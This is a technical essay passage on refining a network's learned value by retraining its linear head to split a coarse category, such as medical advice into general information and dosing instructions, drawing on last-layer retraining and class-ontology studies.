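- The features separate general information from dosing instructions.
- A linear head can turn that separation into the values the company wants.
- Someone specifies which subclass gets which value.

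Even when the features separate the subclasses, a linear head may not be able to produce the values the company wants. In the two-axis example from the discussion of neural collapse, medical advice is at $+1$ on the first axis and legal advice is at $-1$. Suppose the second axis reflects how specific the instructions are, with general medical and general legal information at $+0.05$ and dosing instructions and contract clauses at $-0.05$. The old head has a weight of 1 on the first axis and 0 on the second.

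A weight of $w_2$ on the second axis creates a gap of $0.1w_2$ between the two kinds of medical advice and the same gap between the two kinds of legal advice. With $w_2=10$, general medical information gets 1.5 and dosing instructions get 0.5, as intended. But the weight also has the unintended effect of raising general legal information to $-0.5$ and lowering contract clauses to $-1.5$.

One remedy is to use the second weight only for answers that the first axis identifies as medical. Another is to have more features. A linear head can give the subclass means any values if no mean is a weighted average of the others (with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative). With two features, at most three means can meet this requirement, and the example has four. With hundreds of features, the second condition is much less likely to fail for this reason.

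### The old labels don't rank the subclasses

Representing the subclasses well does not settle the third condition. If a head puts a weight of $c$ on the second axis, the two kinds of medical advice get values of $1\pm0.05c$. Both values are positive for any $c$ between $-20$ and 20, so the network approves both kinds. The head can therefore strongly favour general information, strongly favour dosing instructions or treat them alike, and still make the right decisions on typical examples.

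Ordinary training would probably produce a weight near zero, because of the penalty on large weights or because the labels are numerical targets of exactly 1. But the labelers may not have considered the subclasses equally good. Someone who thought dosing instructions were much riskier, but still acceptable, would have given them the same label.

Reward models offer a practical way to collect the missing judgements. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) models reward as a linear combination of learned features, and adapts it to a new user by keeping the features fixed and fitting new coefficients to that user's preferences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that fitting the coefficients is plain logistic regression once the features are known. To reduce the number of comparisons the user has to make, it chooses each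 new pair of answers by picking the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

For the screening network, one could show people a general answer and a dosing answer to the same question and ask them to choose one. Under the usual preference model, a value gap of 1 means that people choose the general answer $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx73\%$ of the time. A hundred independent comparisons would give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 0.23, so meeting the third condition may not require much data.

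However, personalised reward models have an advantage, because training on raters who disagree favours features that capture their disagreements. If all raters had given both kinds of medical advice the same label, there would have been no disagreement to push the model to distinguish them.

### A small difference needs a large weight

In the example, the subclass means are only 0.1 apart, so a value gap of 1 requires a weight of 10 on the second axis. That weight also multiplies all other variation along the axis. In general, if the subclass means are $\delta$ apart, a gap of $\Delta$ requires a weight of $\Delta/\delta$. The table shows the consequences for a gap of 1.

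| Distance between subclass means | Weight needed | Effect of noise of 0.01 on the value | Effect of a shift of 0.05 on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 5 |

In the middle row, the noise in the value is only 0.1, a tenth of the gap between the two subclasses, so a threshold halfway between them would almost never misclassify an answer.

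Shifting the whole subclass is much more harmful. If general information moves 0.05 towards dosing instructions, its average value falls from 1.5 to 1.0, which is the threshold, and the network misclassifies about half of the subclass. Such a shift could happen if users phrase their questions differently or if the layers below the head are trained further.

The old head's weight on the second axis was zero, so a shift along that axis would not have shown up in its values. Years of reliable approvals would therefore be little evidence that the refined value is reliable. The company would need to test it on new kinds of answers, including ones written in unfamiliar ways. A probe's accuracy on pictures or texts like those it trained on doesn't measure this risk.

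### Retraining only the head

The best-known evidence that a new head can change what a network does comes from work on spurious features, which correlate with a label in the training data but aren't what the label means. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the usual way on datasets with such features, including Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird.

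They then discarded the head, froze everything else, and fitted a new head by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, such as water birds on land. They had only about 500 Waterbirds images for this, compared with 2,048 features, so they used a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged ten fits. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the CivilComments task is to judge whether a comment is toxic.

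| Dataset | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average fell on every dataset because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually predicts the correct label. The gains for the worst groups are still large, and they required no change to the features.

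Retraining more of the network on the same small dataset didn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 93.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with a new last layer, 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers, and 35.6% when they retrained all layers from scratch. With so few examples, starting with good features helps far more than being able to change them.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) qualify these results in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the balance of groups in both the original training data and the data for the new head. The new head gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data. The improvement therefore comes mainly from new information about which feature should count, much as refining a value depends on someone specifying the subclass values.

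Hill and colleagues also measured NC1 and found no strong evidence of neural collapse on any of these four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The success of head retraining on these benchmarks therefore shows little about networks that have collapsed. However, they list 100,352 feature dimensions for the ResNet-50, 49 times the 2,048 its head uses, so they seem to have measured collapse before the network averages its features over positions in the image. The averaged features could be more collapsed.

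A new head can also raise accuracy on one group while lowering it on another. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only on benign cases in the training data. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

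Le and colleagues trace part of the problem to neurons that respond to the patch when an image has one and to the lesion otherwise. A head gives each neuron a single weight, so it can't keep one response and drop the other unless other neurons cancel the unwanted one. This explanation relies on maps of which image regions activate a neuron, and they acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

### Why splitting a concept is a harder test

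The bird's shape helped the original Waterbirds network predict its label, so training favored representing shape. The new head then predicted the same two labels as the old one. Splitting "medical advice", by contrast, requires new labels and a distinction that didn't help predict the old ones. Experiments on spurious features are good evidence that a head can give more weight to a feature the network already represents, but much weaker evidence that a network trained on coarse labels represents the feature needed for the split.

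Pretraining also makes the Waterbirds result look better than it would for a network trained only on coarse labels. Without pretraining on ImageNet, head retraining reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group. A network pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new head. But Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, which makes good features hard to learn from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, head retraining reached 85.0% without pretraining, close to the 88.3% with it.

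One experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues comes closer to an unrewarded distinction. They put a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck and trained a network from scratch on pairs in which the digit always matched the vehicle. The digit alone predicted the label, so the network gained little from learning the vehicles. A new head on this network recognised vehicles about as well as one on a network trained only on digits, which scored 61.4% (guessing gives 50%). When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training pictures instead, a new head came close to the best possible accuracy, so even a small incentive to learn a distinction can greatly improve how well a new head recognises it.

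Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) tested actual splits in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*. They trained networks on coarse labels, then gave them new pictures with fine labels. On CIFAR-100, the 20 superclasses became 100 subclasses, with 10,000 pictures at each stage. On iNaturalist, 123 orders of organisms became 810 species, with 50,000 pictures at each stage. The table shows accuracy on the fine labels in per cent.

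| Second stage of training | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| New head on frozen coarse-trained features | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Whole network, starting from the coarse-trained one | 65.8 | 73.6 |
| Whole network, starting from random weights | 65.4 | 65.7 |

The frozen features contained a lot of subclass information, even though Lin and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 networks for up to 2,000 epochs. Complete collapse would have limited accuracy to 20% on CIFAR-100 and about 15% on iNaturalist. A new head trained on these features still scored about 13 points lower than full retraining on CIFAR-100 and about 23 points lower on iNaturalist.

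The gap comes from the frozen features, not from a lack of fine labels. When Lin and colleagues also supplied fine labels for the first-stage pictures, the new head improved only from 52.6% to 53.8% on CIFAR-100, while the fully retrained network improved from 65.8% to 71.3%. These figures are averages over all subclasses, so some splits may have worked well with a new head while others, probably those between similar subclasses, needed retraining.

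### Relearning a distinction that has merged

If general information and dosing instructions have the same features, any head, even a nonlinear one, gives them the same value. The distinction is still in the input, so a network can learn it again if training changes the layers below the head. Fitting the new head to an earlier layer where the subclasses are still separate takes less compute.

Full retraining is the more general solution, and coarse training can still help with it. On iNaturalist, starting from the coarse-trained network gave almost eight points more than starting from random weights. The starting point made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, so the benefit depends on the data. Coarse training didn't prevent the network from learning the subclasses later on either dataset.

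The old coarse labels can also reduce the number of fine labels needed. A network with separate outputs for the subclasses implies a probability for the superclass,

$$P(\text{medical advice})=P(\text{general information})+P(\text{dosing instructions}).$$

An old example labelled "medical advice" can train this sum without being relabelled. On iNaturalist, adding old examples in this way raised accuracy from 73.6% to 83.6%. Having the network guess the old pictures' fine labels, and using the coarse labels to correct those guesses, raised it to 84.3%. With true fine labels for all pictures, accuracy was 84.5%, so the old labels gave nearly all the benefit of relabelling the first half.

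This works only if someone has kept the old data and the new categories fit inside the old ones. Revisions of real label systems are often messier. *CLEO* (2024) describes a street-scene collection that later split "billboard" into several kinds of sign, and notes that a split need not cover everything in the old class. In the same collection, Lin and colleagues found new classes that combined parts of several old ones. The sum then no longer holds exactly. Training on it did no better in that collection than training separate heads for the old and new labels.

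Retraining the whole network can have side effects that a new head avoids. If the company changes the lower layers to separate dosing instructions from general information, the features for legal advice may change too. The company then needs to retest any other head that uses those features. Lin and colleagues don't measure these side effects, because they score only the newest labels and keep all the old data. Adding a new head leaves the features and all other heads unchanged, and the company can restore the old head if the refinement goes wrong.

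### When the old task weakens the distinction

A refined value depends on a distinction that the old value didn't use. The old labels don't require the network to keep that distinction, though training may preserve it for another reason, for example because it helps separate other superclasses.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, observed such a loss on CelebA. They trained many kinds of pretrained networks to recognise blond hair, and fitted a new head to predict gender before and after this training. For many of the networks, gender became harder to predict, even though it is correlated with the label. The same test showed no consistent trend for the background in Waterbirds or the world region in a set of satellite images, so the loss isn't inevitable.

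The owner of a hair-colour network may later want it to treat blond men and blond women differently, perhaps to correct its high error rate on blond men. For many of these networks, the pretrained version would have been a better source for that distinction than the version trained on hair colour. It is easy to keep a copy of the pretrained network, and a new value can use its features alongside those of the current network.
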